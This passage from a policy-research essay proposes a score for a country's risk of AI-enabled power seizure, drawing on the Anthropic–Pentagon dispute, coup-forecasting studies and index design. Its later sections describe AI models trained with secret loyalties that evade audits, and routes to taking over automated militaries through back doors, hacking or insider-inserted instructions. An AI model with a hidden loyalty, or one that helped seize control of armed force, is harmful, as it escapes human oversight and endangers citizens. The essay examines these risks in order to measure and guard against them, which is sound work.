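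Public evidence suggests that the armed forces of democracies use AI far more for analysis than for coercion. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for military users allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

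Software of this kind can replace analysts and staff officers, who might otherwise warn someone or refuse to help a plotter. But it cannot occupy a parliament, so plotters in a country that uses AI only in this way still need soldiers for a coup. Such a country should not score 0.10 on division of control merely because one office runs the software.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Department of Defense says it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders can't easily tell how strict this is in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker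 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons the directive has affected.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, Trump gave it 90 days and told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgment. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that the term "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning. That also makes such weapons hard to count for a control score.

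Even the 2023 version of the directive does little to prevent centralized control. It concerns whether a human exercises judgment, and a general who personally directed ten thousand armed drones would be exercising it. The United States could therefore follow the directive fully and still score very low on division of control. The directive is also Pentagon policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it without asking Congress.

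Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, divides authority over force more explicitly. The defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and command passes to the chancellor in a declared state of defence. The government may use the military against armed insurgents at home only if the police can't cope, and it must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. These rules apply whether the army sends soldiers or machines. But a demand from parliament, like the South Korean Assembly's vote to end martial law, would stop robots only if the robots or their operators obeyed it.

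Both countries therefore regulate how their governments use force, but neither seems to have a public rule like the one Forethought proposes, which would limit how much automated force one person may direct.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent case of a supplier trying to limit military AI. The company's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

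At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

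Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. In September, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
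| Was the Pentagon punishing speech? | Yes, it retaliated against public criticism | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the hearing had to come first | Yes, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models through a back door. The Pentagon had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The majority in Washington relied instead on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority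 also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

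### How much courts and suppliers can prevent

Lin's ruling is good evidence that American courts are independent. Six months after the president and his secretary of war acted against a company, Lin found that they had broken the law. An expert scoring limits on the executive should count the ruling in the country's favour.

The Anthropic case is weak evidence that courts will keep control of automated force divided, so it is of little help in estimating $d$, the yearly chance that institutions will divide control. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, as Lin stressed. The two courts were deciding whether the government could punish a supplier for insisting on limits, not whether the limits should exist or how many people should command an autonomous weapon.

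Congress could write limits on military AI into law, but it also passed the 2018 act that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Only the appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under that act, so Lin could not rule on both designations.

Suppliers are a weak check for a simpler reason. A plotter who depends on five commanders needs all of them to agree, but a government that wants a weapon needs only one willing supplier. If each of five suppliers has an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is

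$$0.8^5\approx0.33$$

Suppose the government punishes one company, and the others' chance of refusing falls to 60%. If we use that figure for all five, the chance that they all refuse drops to 8%. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar concern in her dissent in Washington, warning that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Journalists and legislators would then hear less about what the government was asking for.

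Anthropic's limits existed only in contracts, so they would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a deployed model. If an official had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out.

A supplier with stronger control would be a more effective check but also a greater danger. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious when few companies can do the work. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If armies depended on one of these companies, its refusal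 would be hard to get around, but its chief executive might also be able to tamper with their weapons.

A seizure score should treat the power to block an order differently from the power to give one. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses and gave the company no way to direct Claude in the field. Colonel Kim similarly had the authority to keep the helicopters out of Seoul's airspace but not to send them anywhere. A country is safer when several independent bodies can block orders, but less safe when a single company can secretly change how weapons behave, even if the company has used that ability only to prevent abuses.

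The Washington ruling could also discourage suppliers from building machines that refuse unlawful orders. The Pentagon in principle has no reason to object to such refusals, since it asks only for lawful uses, but officials and suppliers can disagree about what is lawful. A company that trained a robot to refuse an order would be restricting the robot's function, and on the majority's reading, it could be labelled a supply-chain risk even if its intentions were good.

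Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. That seems a fair comment on how much pressure a government can put on a supplier, but nobody in the case had accused the Pentagon of planning to seize power, and the product was a language model rather than a robot army.

### Institutions may not last as long as the robots

Counting today's courts and legislature as protection in a score relies on their staying strong for as long as the automated force exists. The V-Dem Institute's latest figures for the United States suggest that this is risky. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in 2025, to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell the most, by a third, to its lowest point in over a century.

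The decline was unusually fast. According to Nord and colleagues, one of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. The estimates rest on experts' judgments, and the true decline could be smaller or larger. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses its favourable assessment of the 2024 vote. The courts were also still working eight months after the period these figures cover, when Lin ruled against the president.

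A smaller decline would be enough to change Country A's ranking. If it lost a third of its score for limits on the executive, that score would fall from 0.95 to 0.63, and its plain average would fall from 0.71 to 0.63. It would then rank as more vulnerable than Country B, whose average is 0.65, even though nobody had bought or reassigned any robots and the main danger had been there all along.

Slower decay matters too, because military equipment can stay in service for decades. If a country has a 3% chance each year of serious institutional decline, the chance that it gets through 20 years without one is

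$$0.97^{20}\approx0.54$$

A robot fleet that lasted 20 years would therefore have a 46% chance of outliving the institutions meant to restrain its commanders. The 3% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Nord and colleagues identified ten newly declining countries in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom, though not all ten started with strong institutions and some of the declines are mild.

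Institutions can also recover. Brazil and Poland are among ten countries that V-Dem classes as turning back towards democracy after a decline. A recovering legislature could divide control that an earlier government had centralized. But recovery can be slow. Poland's new government began restoring democratic institutions soon after the 2023 election, yet by 2025 the country was still below its 2015 level of democracy. Recovery may not happen at all if a leader who commands the robots cancels the next election.

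Institutions are also most likely to fail when a country most needs them. A leader who wants sole command of automated force has good reason to weaken the legislature first, so $d$ may fall just as the leader tries to centralize control. If $d$ falls from 20% to 2% while $s$ rises from 1% to 3%, the chance that a seizure comes before reform rises from 5% to 60%. An index that treats the two changes as independent would miss most of that increase.

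### Whether weak institutions come first

Some people expect AI-enabled coups to happen first in developing countries. Most of these countries buy advanced AI from abroad, and the laws and company policies that restrain its use where it is made may not protect them. Their courts and newspapers are also often weaker. A foreign company or government could help a small local group take power in return for mining rights or political support. Plotters elsewhere could then copy the methods that worked.

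Parts of this have precedents. In 1954 the United States backed a coup in Guatemala against a government that had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that technicians from Huawei, a Chinese company, had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Anthropic's limits also protected foreigners less than Americans, because its ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare had no such restriction.

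The prediction is more convincing for surveillance and political manipulation than for armed robots. Surveillance software is fairly cheap to import, while a large robot force is expensive, and rich countries will probably be able to build one first. Plotters in a country with weak institutions may not need robots anyway, because ordinary soldiers can carry out a coup. V-Dem's report describes a resurgence of military coups in the Sahel, just south of the Sahara.

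If the first AI-enabled coups happened in countries with weak institutions, they would do little to show that strong institutions offset centralized control. A country that scores 0.20 on every component gets 0.20 from the plain average, the geometric mean and the minimum, so a coup there would fit all three rules equally well. Strong democracies might also have avoided coups only because their armies hadn't yet bought enough robots.

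It would be useful to compare seizure rates in countries with equally centralized control but different institutions, though nobody can do this yet. Suppose two groups of countries all score 0.10 on control, but one averages 0.90 on institutions and the other 0.30. If seizures were equally common in both groups, institutions should get no credit at that level of control. If seizures were much rarer in the first group, some offsetting would be justified, provided the groups did not differ in other important ways, such as wealth.

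Dependence on foreign suppliers should affect the control score now. A company that can change the software in most of a country's robots is a danger wherever it is based, but a foreign one is harder to restrain. Domestic courts could order their government to stop using the robots but might have no power over the company. Good institutions would then offset less of the danger than in a country that made and maintained its own machines.

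## What the record of coups says about offsetting

Nobody can yet compare countries with robot armies, but there is a long record of coups by human soldiers. *Political Fragility*, an IMF working paper (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga et al., 2024), uses Powell and Thyne's data to count 491 coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023, about half of which succeeded.

These cases might fit an additive pattern, in which strong institutions lower the risk by the same amount everywhere; an interactive pattern, in which the amount depends on other conditions in the country; or a threshold pattern, in which the amount changes sharply at some point. The evidence rules out very little, mainly because the same data can look additive or interactive depending on how one measures risk.

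### What the IMF studies found

Cebotari and colleagues trained a coup-forecasting model on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. There were 293 coups and coup attempts in that period, and about 2.6% of country-years had at least one. For each country and year, the model used 55 measurements from the year before, on topics such as income, population, governance, conflict and public finances.

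The model was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. A decision tree splits the cases repeatedly, for example by income and then by economic growth, until each group contains mostly coups or mostly years without one. The IMF team grew 1,000 trees, each from a random sample of the cases. Because a tree can split by growth among poor countries only, the forest can pick up interactions and thresholds that nobody specified in advance.

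The strongest predictor of a coup was a young population, followed by a recent coup, then low income, economic and political instability, conflict and weak democracy. Most of these effects levelled off. Risk stopped falling once income passed about $2,500 per person or growth passed 5 to 6% a year, and a past coup had little effect after about 23 years without another.

The team then tested the model on 2020–22, years left out of its training data. Nine of the ten countries that had coups, all but Myanmar, were among the 25 with the highest forecasts. Given a random coup case and a random case without a coup, the model rates the coup case as riskier about 88% of the time. But the forecasts were fairly low. The chart of the 25 riskiest countries stops at 20% a year, and 16 of those countries had no coup.

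The results most relevant to offsetting are about combinations of conditions. Weak growth raised the forecast coup risk more in poor, unequal or undemocratic countries, and a loss of political stability raised it more where the rule of law was weak. Shocks hardly changed the risk in countries with strong "structural fundamentals", a category that includes income and education as well as governance. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025), in *State Fragility*, build on this idea by defining a fragile state as one that reacts to a large shock out of proportion to its size. Their coup results come from the earlier paper, so they aren't independent confirmation.

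If strong institutions protect a country most when conditions are worst, a plain average gives them too little weight and would seem to overstate Country A's vulnerability. However, the middle view of offsetting predicts that institutions protect a country least when control of AI is most centralized.

But recessions, inflation and unrest mostly give people reasons to attempt a coup, while centralized control gives them the means. A government that handles grievances well may still be unable to stop someone who commands enough force.

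The IMF data provide little evidence about the means of carrying out a coup. Coup risk was higher where the armed forces made up more than about 1% of the labour force, and lower after military spending rose. Cebotari and colleagues suggest that higher spending might satisfy officers or pay for rival units that keep one another in check. Rival units would be a form of divided control, but none of the variables measures how many commanders a plotter would need.

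### How additive causes can look interactive

There is also a statistical reason not to read too much into the IMF's interactions. Researchers often model rare events with logistic regression, which adds up the causes and then converts the total, $z$, into a probability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The total is called the log-odds. Suppose strong institutions always lower it by 2. The other numbers below are invented too.

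| | Log-odds with weak institutions | Risk with weak institutions | Risk with strong institutions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk country | −4 | 1.8% | 0.25% | 1.6 points |
| High-risk country | −1 | 27% | 4.7% | 22 points |

Institutions lower the log-odds of a coup by the same amount in both countries, but they prevent about 14 times as many coups in the high-risk one. Comparing probabilities alone would therefore suggest a strong interaction between institutions and danger. Comparing ratios would suggest a slight interaction in the other direction, because institutions divide the risk by about seven in the low-risk country and by less than six in the high-risk one.

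Cebotari and colleagues measure each factor's contribution to the *probability* of a coup, so some of the interactions they found could appear even if all the causes simply added up in the log-odds. Some of the levelling off could also appear in that case, since a risk of 1% has little room to fall.

This also means that a curved relationship between a score and coup risk is not a reason to reject averaging. An index builder could average the components and then convert the result into a probability with a curve like the logistic one. Country A would still rank as safer than Country B, because the curve changes the distances between countries but keeps their order.

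Fitting a standard logistic model to coups would not show whether institutions can offset centralized control either, because the model assumes that institutions change the log-odds of a coup by the same amount whether or not control is centralized. If centralized control adds 3 to the log-odds and excellent institutions subtract 3, they cancel exactly. Suppose institutions actually do nothing once control is centralized. The model would still estimate a single average effect of institutions across all countries. If control is divided in most of them, that effect would look large, and the model would wrongly apply it to Country A, where control is centralized.

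### A student project that points to the military

The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes another set of models, which master's students built using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. The students' summary gives no overall measure of accuracy, so their work deserves less weight than the IMF's. Growth is one of the IMF's main predictors, but the students found that growth, inflation and poverty predict little on their own.

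The students' best predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next one. This seems to favour the view that control of force is decisive, but other factors could still offset a predictor with a heavy weight. Military influence is also close to the outcome being predicted, since officers who already share power have less left to seize.

Their results on hybrid regimes, countries that hold elections but rig them or have constitutions that their leaders ignore, are more useful. Rising poverty and military spending increased the risk of a coup more in hybrid regimes than in full democracies or full autocracies. The IMF team similarly found low risk at both ends of its autocracy scale, although in sub-Saharan Africa coups mostly happened under the most autocratic governments.

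This is a problem for any score that always treats stronger institutions as safer, including a plain average. A dictatorship that allows some opposition and a partly independent court may become more exposed to a coup for a while. Dawes's case for simple sums required that an increase in each variable always move the outcome in the same direction, and institutional strength may not do this at the bottom of the scale. The students found that stronger judicial constraints went with higher coup risk. They suggest that rulers in some of these countries use the courts as a weapon. Another possible reason is that the harshest dictatorships have both powerless courts and few coups.

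The models missed both the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students explain that a model based on structural conditions cannot detect crises that come from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. That limit is reasonable for a tool that screens for military coups, but more serious for a seizure score, which has to work in countries with relatively strong institutions.

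### Do rich democracies pass a threshold?

Coups are much rarer in democracies. According to Cebotari and colleagues, about 92% of coup attempts since 1950 took place in autocracies, where 53% succeeded. Since about half of all attempts succeeded, these rounded figures imply that fewer than one in four attempts in democracies did. Institutions may therefore have made coups both rarer and less likely to succeed, at least when plotters needed soldiers.

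The best-known evidence for a threshold concerns income. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income was $6,055 per person in 1985 dollars. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell. These figures cover every kind of democratic breakdown, not only coups.

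Rich democracies also survived recessions. According to the article's text, democracies with incomes above $6,055 went through a total of 252 years of economic crisis without a collapse, but its table lists only 136 years of flat or falling income above $6,000.

Przeworski and Limongi also fitted a smooth curve to the same data, so the threshold above which democracies appear to become safe may not be real.

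| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy | Share that fell each year | Smooth curve's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 113 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 121 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Over 7,000 | 619 | 0% | 0.06% |

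A risk of 0.06% a year gives about 0.4 expected collapses in 619 years, so seeing none is the most likely result even if the risk falls smoothly and never reaches zero.

Income is also a poor stand-in for institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that historical factors make some countries both rich and democratic. When they control for lasting differences between countries, the link between income and democracy disappears.

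The political scientist Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) offers more direct support for a threshold. He treats surviving democracies as a mixture of consolidated ones, which are no longer at risk of returning to authoritarian rule, and others that have survived only because circumstances were favourable. He found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that preceded a democracy affect whether it consolidates, and that recessions predict when unconsolidated democracies fall.

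A score based on average risk can hide the difference between the two groups. If 80% of democracies have no risk and the other 20%, the unconsolidated ones, have a 5% yearly risk, the average is 1%, which is wrong for every country. Democracies that have survived longer are also more likely to be in the safe group, even if surviving doesn't make any of them safer. After 20 years, about 64% of the unconsolidated democracies in this example would have fallen, and only about 8% of the surviving democracies would still be at risk. The IMF's finding about 23 years without a coup could partly reflect this effect.

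Svolik's account fits a threshold better than an average, but the threshold applies to institutions. Once a democracy has consolidated, a recession no longer endangers it. The third view of offsetting needs a threshold that applies to centralized control of AI. Country A might be past both thresholds, and Svolik's data can't show which one would determine its vulnerability.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) separates military coups from takeovers by leaders already in office. It finds that new democracies become more secure against coups over time, but not against these takeovers. South Korea's president tried to overpower the legislature in 2024, although his country was rich and had been democratic for decades. In a country where the head of state commands the robots, the threat would come from that leader, and protection against disloyal generals would not address it.

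Estimates based on past breakdowns can also be slow to reflect a new danger. Treisman (2021) reported that, based on historical data, the United States had a far lower risk of democratic breakdown than any democracy that had failed. V-Dem's measure of American democracy fell by 24% in 2025. Democracy can decline without breaking down, so Treisman may still be right, but few people using the historical record would have forecast such a large drop.

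### Tests that could separate the three views

Researchers could give the logistic model a way to show that offsetting fails. Let $C$ be 1 if control is centralized and 0 if it's divided, and let $I$ be 1 if institutions are strong and 0 if they are weak. The log-odds of a seizure are then

$$z=a+bC+cI+dCI$$

The last part is an interaction term, so strong institutions change the log-odds by $c$ when control is divided and by $c+d$ when it is centralized. The table uses the same numbers as before, with $a=-4$, $b=3$ and $c=-2$. Under all three views, the risk is 1.8% for a country with weak institutions and divided control, 0.25% for one with strong institutions and divided control, and 27% for one with weak institutions and centralized control. The views give different risks only for a country like A, which has strong institutions and centralized control.

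| View | $d$ | Country A's yearly risk | Chance that A gets through ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions keep their full effect | 0 | 4.7% | 62% |
| Institutions keep part of it | 1.5 | 18% | 13% |
| Control overrides institutions | 2 | 27% | 4% |

The third view also predicts that the effect of institutions disappears at a particular level of control. To test this, a researcher would need a graded measure of control and separate estimates of the effect of institutions above and below several possible limits.

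Telling these views apart requires enough countries like A. With 20 of them, about 12 would get through a decade without a seizure under the first view, about three under the second and about one under the third. The first view would be fairly easy to tell from the others, but the second and third would be hard to tell from each other. Nearly two thirds of coups since 1950 came within five years of another coup in a neighbouring country, so 20 countries in one region might provide much less evidence than 20 scattered ones.

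Necessary condition analysis, which the management scholar Jan Dul introduced in 2016, tests whether a good outcome ever occurs without a given factor, whereas regression estimates how much the factor changes the outcome on average. For a seizure score, a researcher would plot each country's division of control on the horizontal axis and how safe it proved to be, such as its years without a seizure, on the vertical axis. If divided control is necessary for safety, the upper left corner of the plot should be empty, because a country there would be safe despite centralized control.

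The researcher then draws a line along the edge of the empty area and measures that area as a share of the whole plot. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and no country scoring below 0.20 on control scores above 0.50 on safety. The empty rectangle covers $0.2\times0.5=0.10$ of the plot, which is the border between what Dul calls a small and a medium effect.

The first view predicts many countries with strong institutions in that corner, the second predicts a few, and the third predicts almost none, provided the researcher observes them for long enough. Even a country with a 27% risk of a coup in a given year will probably avoid one, so a plot of a single year would put many countries in the corner by luck.

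The corner can also be empty for reasons unrelated to necessity. There may be no countries with both centralized control and strong institutions, or the outcome may be so rare that its absence is weak evidence. For example, the rich democracies that never fell leave the corner for high income and collapse empty, but the smooth curve predicts that too. The method is most useful together with a regression, and a researcher should check how often chance alone would leave a gap of the same size.

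### What changes when soldiers are no longer needed

Neither test can yet be run on automated force, because all of these coups relied on human forces. The IMF paper's variables include the number of troops and the size of the military budget, but not who commands automated weapons. Even a general with sole formal command of the army depended on officers who, in Singh's account, were trying to guess which side would win.

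Institutions have therefore both reduced the number of attempts and made soldiers reluctant to join them, and automation could remove the effect on soldiers while leaving the other in place. If the total effect on the log-odds is −2 and three quarters of it comes from soldiers' reluctance, only −0.5 would remain, and Country A's yearly risk would be 18% instead of 4.7%. Nobody knows the real split, because no country in the record has had one effect without the other.

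Better data on human coups could still reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could record how many independent units the plotter needed in each attempt and test whether strong institutions helped less when that number was small. The case for offsetting would be stronger if institutions helped as much against plots that needed two units as against plots that needed twenty. If they helped less as the number fell, that would be the closest historical evidence that they might do little against a plotter who needs no units at all.

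## How to build a score that limits offsetting

The record of human coups does not show how much credit Country A should get for its courts. Anyone building a seizure score still has to choose a formula, and every formula implies a view of how seizures happen. It is safer to write down that view first and derive the formula from it than to pick a familiar average and find out later what view it implies.

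### From routes to a formula

Someone building the score can start by listing the ways to seize power and what each would require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated military, including political subversion, back doors, instructions that insiders insert, and hacking. Hacking may especially appeal to foreign enemies, because a successful attack gives them the defender's weapons. A group outside the state might also build an automated force from scratch. With the older methods added, there are four routes.

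| Route | What the plotter needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup with human soldiers | Commanders and troops who obey | Professional norms, courts, legislature, press |
| Takeover of existing robots | Command authority, altered software or a successful hack | Divided command, approvals that the machines enforce, secure software |
| New robot force | Factories, parts and AI that nobody is watching | Inspection of factories and large robot fleets |
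| Removal of checks by a leader in office | Loyalists in the courts, legislature and agencies | Courts, legislature, press, elections |

The next step is to decide how to combine the safeguard scores. Skaaning and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, suggest asking whether a low score on one component should lower the others, and whether a high score on another can make up for it. For example, they consider voting rights and competitive elections both necessary for representative government, so they multiply the two scores. For the right to vote and problems with voter registration, they instead take an average in which the right to vote counts twice as much.

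Courts, a free press and law-abiding officers can partly replace one another against a coup by human soldiers, so averaging their scores is reasonable. But some safeguards on armed robots cannot replace one another. Suppose a country scores 0.90 for requiring several officials to approve an armed deployment, but 0.10 for software security because one technician can remove the approval requirement. The average is 0.50, even though the approvals don't stop the technician. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.10, and a power mean with a very low $p$, such as −5, gives 0.11.

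A plotter will usually take the easiest route, so the worst route should dominate the overall score. One simple formula is

$$S=\min(I,\;c+g)$$

Here $I$ is the average of the three institutional scores, and $c$ is the score for division of control. The allowance $g$ is credit for ways institutions might still help once control is centralized, such as by discouraging seizure attempts. With $g$ at 0.25, Country A scores 0.35 and Country B scores 0.65.

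The formula uses the same $I$ for coups by soldiers and for leaders who dismantle the checks on themselves. Officers' norms matter less in the second case, but scoring that route on courts and press alone would only change A's 0.92 to 0.93. Taking the minimum is a more serious simplification because it leaves out the second-worst route. A country that scored 0.35 on both sides of the formula would get the same score as A despite being in more danger. A builder with good estimates of the probabilities could add up the risks, as in the two-route model, but nobody has such estimates yet.

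The allowance also makes the disagreement about offsetting explicit. Someone who thinks institutions are useless against a group with enough robots would set $g$ to zero. A $g$ of 1 would let good institutions offset centralized control completely, which is more than a plain average allows.

Correlations should not decide which components belong together. Skaaning and Hudson generally leave out indicators that are only weakly related to the others in their group, though they make exceptions for important ones. That makes sense when the indicators all measure the same thing, such as judicial independence. But control of robots may have little to do with the quality of the courts, so the same test could remove the most important component. Principal component analysis uses correlations to set weights, and in da Silva Vieira and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods, it gave first place to the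 country that scored zero on both environmental measures.

### Measuring centralized control

Analysts cannot infer the control score from a country's reputation as a democracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different regimes and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism "do not map neatly to regime type". Those features include centralized data, gaps in oversight and close links between administrative and military systems. They do not require especially advanced AI, so a survey of only the newest systems would miss some of the danger.

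Centralized control can decide the outcome of a power seizure only if the country has a lot of automated force and few people can command it. A score based only on how many people hold command would rate a country with a single police robot as extremely vulnerable. Counting only robots would penalize a country for having a large fleet, even if command of that fleet were well divided.

Multiplying the two avoids both mistakes. Let

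$$q=\frac{\text{armed robots}\times\text{largest share one small group can direct}}{\text{robots a seizure would need}}$$

A $q$ of 1 means that some group has just enough automated force to take power. The control score could then be

$$c=\begin{cases}1-0.8q & \text{if } q\le 1\\ 0.3-0.1q & \text{if } 1<q\le 3\\ 0 & \text{if } q>3\end{cases}$$

A country scores 1 if nobody can direct any armed robots, 0.20 if one group can direct just enough to seize power, and zero if one group can direct at least three times that many. If a seizure would take 1,000 robots, the country scores 0.20 when one group can direct 1,000 and zero when one group can direct 3,000 or more.

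| | Armed robots | Largest share one group can direct | $q$ | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3,000 | 67% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Country B | 5,000 | 8.8% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Small fleet, one commander | 50 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| No armed robots | 0 | – | 0 | 1.00 |

B has more robots than A, but no small group can direct enough of them. The country with no armed robots gets a perfect control score. That score must not make up for bad courts, and in the formula above it can't, because control can only lower the overall score. A dictatorship without robots that scored 0.10 on each institutional component would get 0.10 overall, whereas a plain average of all four components would give it 0.33.

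The 1,000 is the hardest number to estimate. One starting point is the size of the units that carried out past coups. The number should be higher if loyal troops could reach the capital quickly, and lower if some soldiers would join the plotters as soon as the robots moved. Whoever builds the score also has to define "small group", for example as three people or the management of one company.

Inspectors could collect several kinds of evidence for the rest.

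| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robots, and civilian ones that someone could quickly arm | Total automated force | Factories may be able to make many more at short notice |
| Approvals needed for an armed deployment | How many people would have to cooperate | Officials who owe their jobs to one leader may act as one person |
| Largest share of the fleet that runs one supplier's software | How much force a supplier could redirect | Different suppliers may rely on the same underlying AI model |
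| People who can install updates or turn off refusals | Ways around the chain of command | Emergency powers may be secret |
| Time other forces need to reach the capital | How many robots a seizure would need | Those forces may wait to see who wins |

Inspectors would work out how many robots each person or group on the list could direct by any method, and use the largest number. If no official could send out robots alone but one contractor could redirect 2,000 of them, Country A would score 0.10, no matter how many signatures its regulations required.

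For things that are hard to observe, V-Dem says it typically has five or more experts rate each indicator, so a single mistaken judgment has limited influence. A seizure score could use such panels to judge, for instance, whether the officials who approve deployments are independent in practice. But if all the experts rely on the same official chart of the chain of command, they may agree closely and all be wrong.

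### Loyalties that inspectors cannot see

An AI system that secretly serves one person or organization could pass every inspection of who gives it orders. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that audits that test only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them. It also reports that a publicly deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

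Even when inspectors cannot tell whether an AI model is secretly loyal to someone, they can assess the opportunity to create and exploit such loyalty. They can record who trained the model, who could have changed the training data, whether independent auditors had access to the model's internals, and what share of deployed AI systems would follow the same hidden instruction.

Suppose Country B checks every software update, but one company trained the model that runs 60% of its robots. If that model were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, he could direct 3,000 robots. B's control score would drop from 0.65 to zero, and its overall score from 0.65 to 0.25. In that case, Country A's overall score would also be 0.25 if it bought all its robots from one company.

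A builder could estimate the probability of a secret loyalty and use it to average the two results, but the average would be hard to interpret. At a 5% probability, B would get 0.63, which describes neither situation. Publishing both numbers is more informative, and it gives governments a reason to let auditors in, since a good audit could justify dropping the lower one. But armies keep secrets for legitimate reasons, so if the index always used the lower number for countries that refused inspection, most military powers might end up with nearly the same score.

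### Giving zero and the cutoff a fixed meaning

Many indices give zero to the worst country in the sample, which makes the scale sensitive to outliers, as *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) notes. Skaaning and Hudson describe measures on which zero is the worst result any country had in any year covered. On others, zero also has an absolute meaning, such as no voting rights at all.

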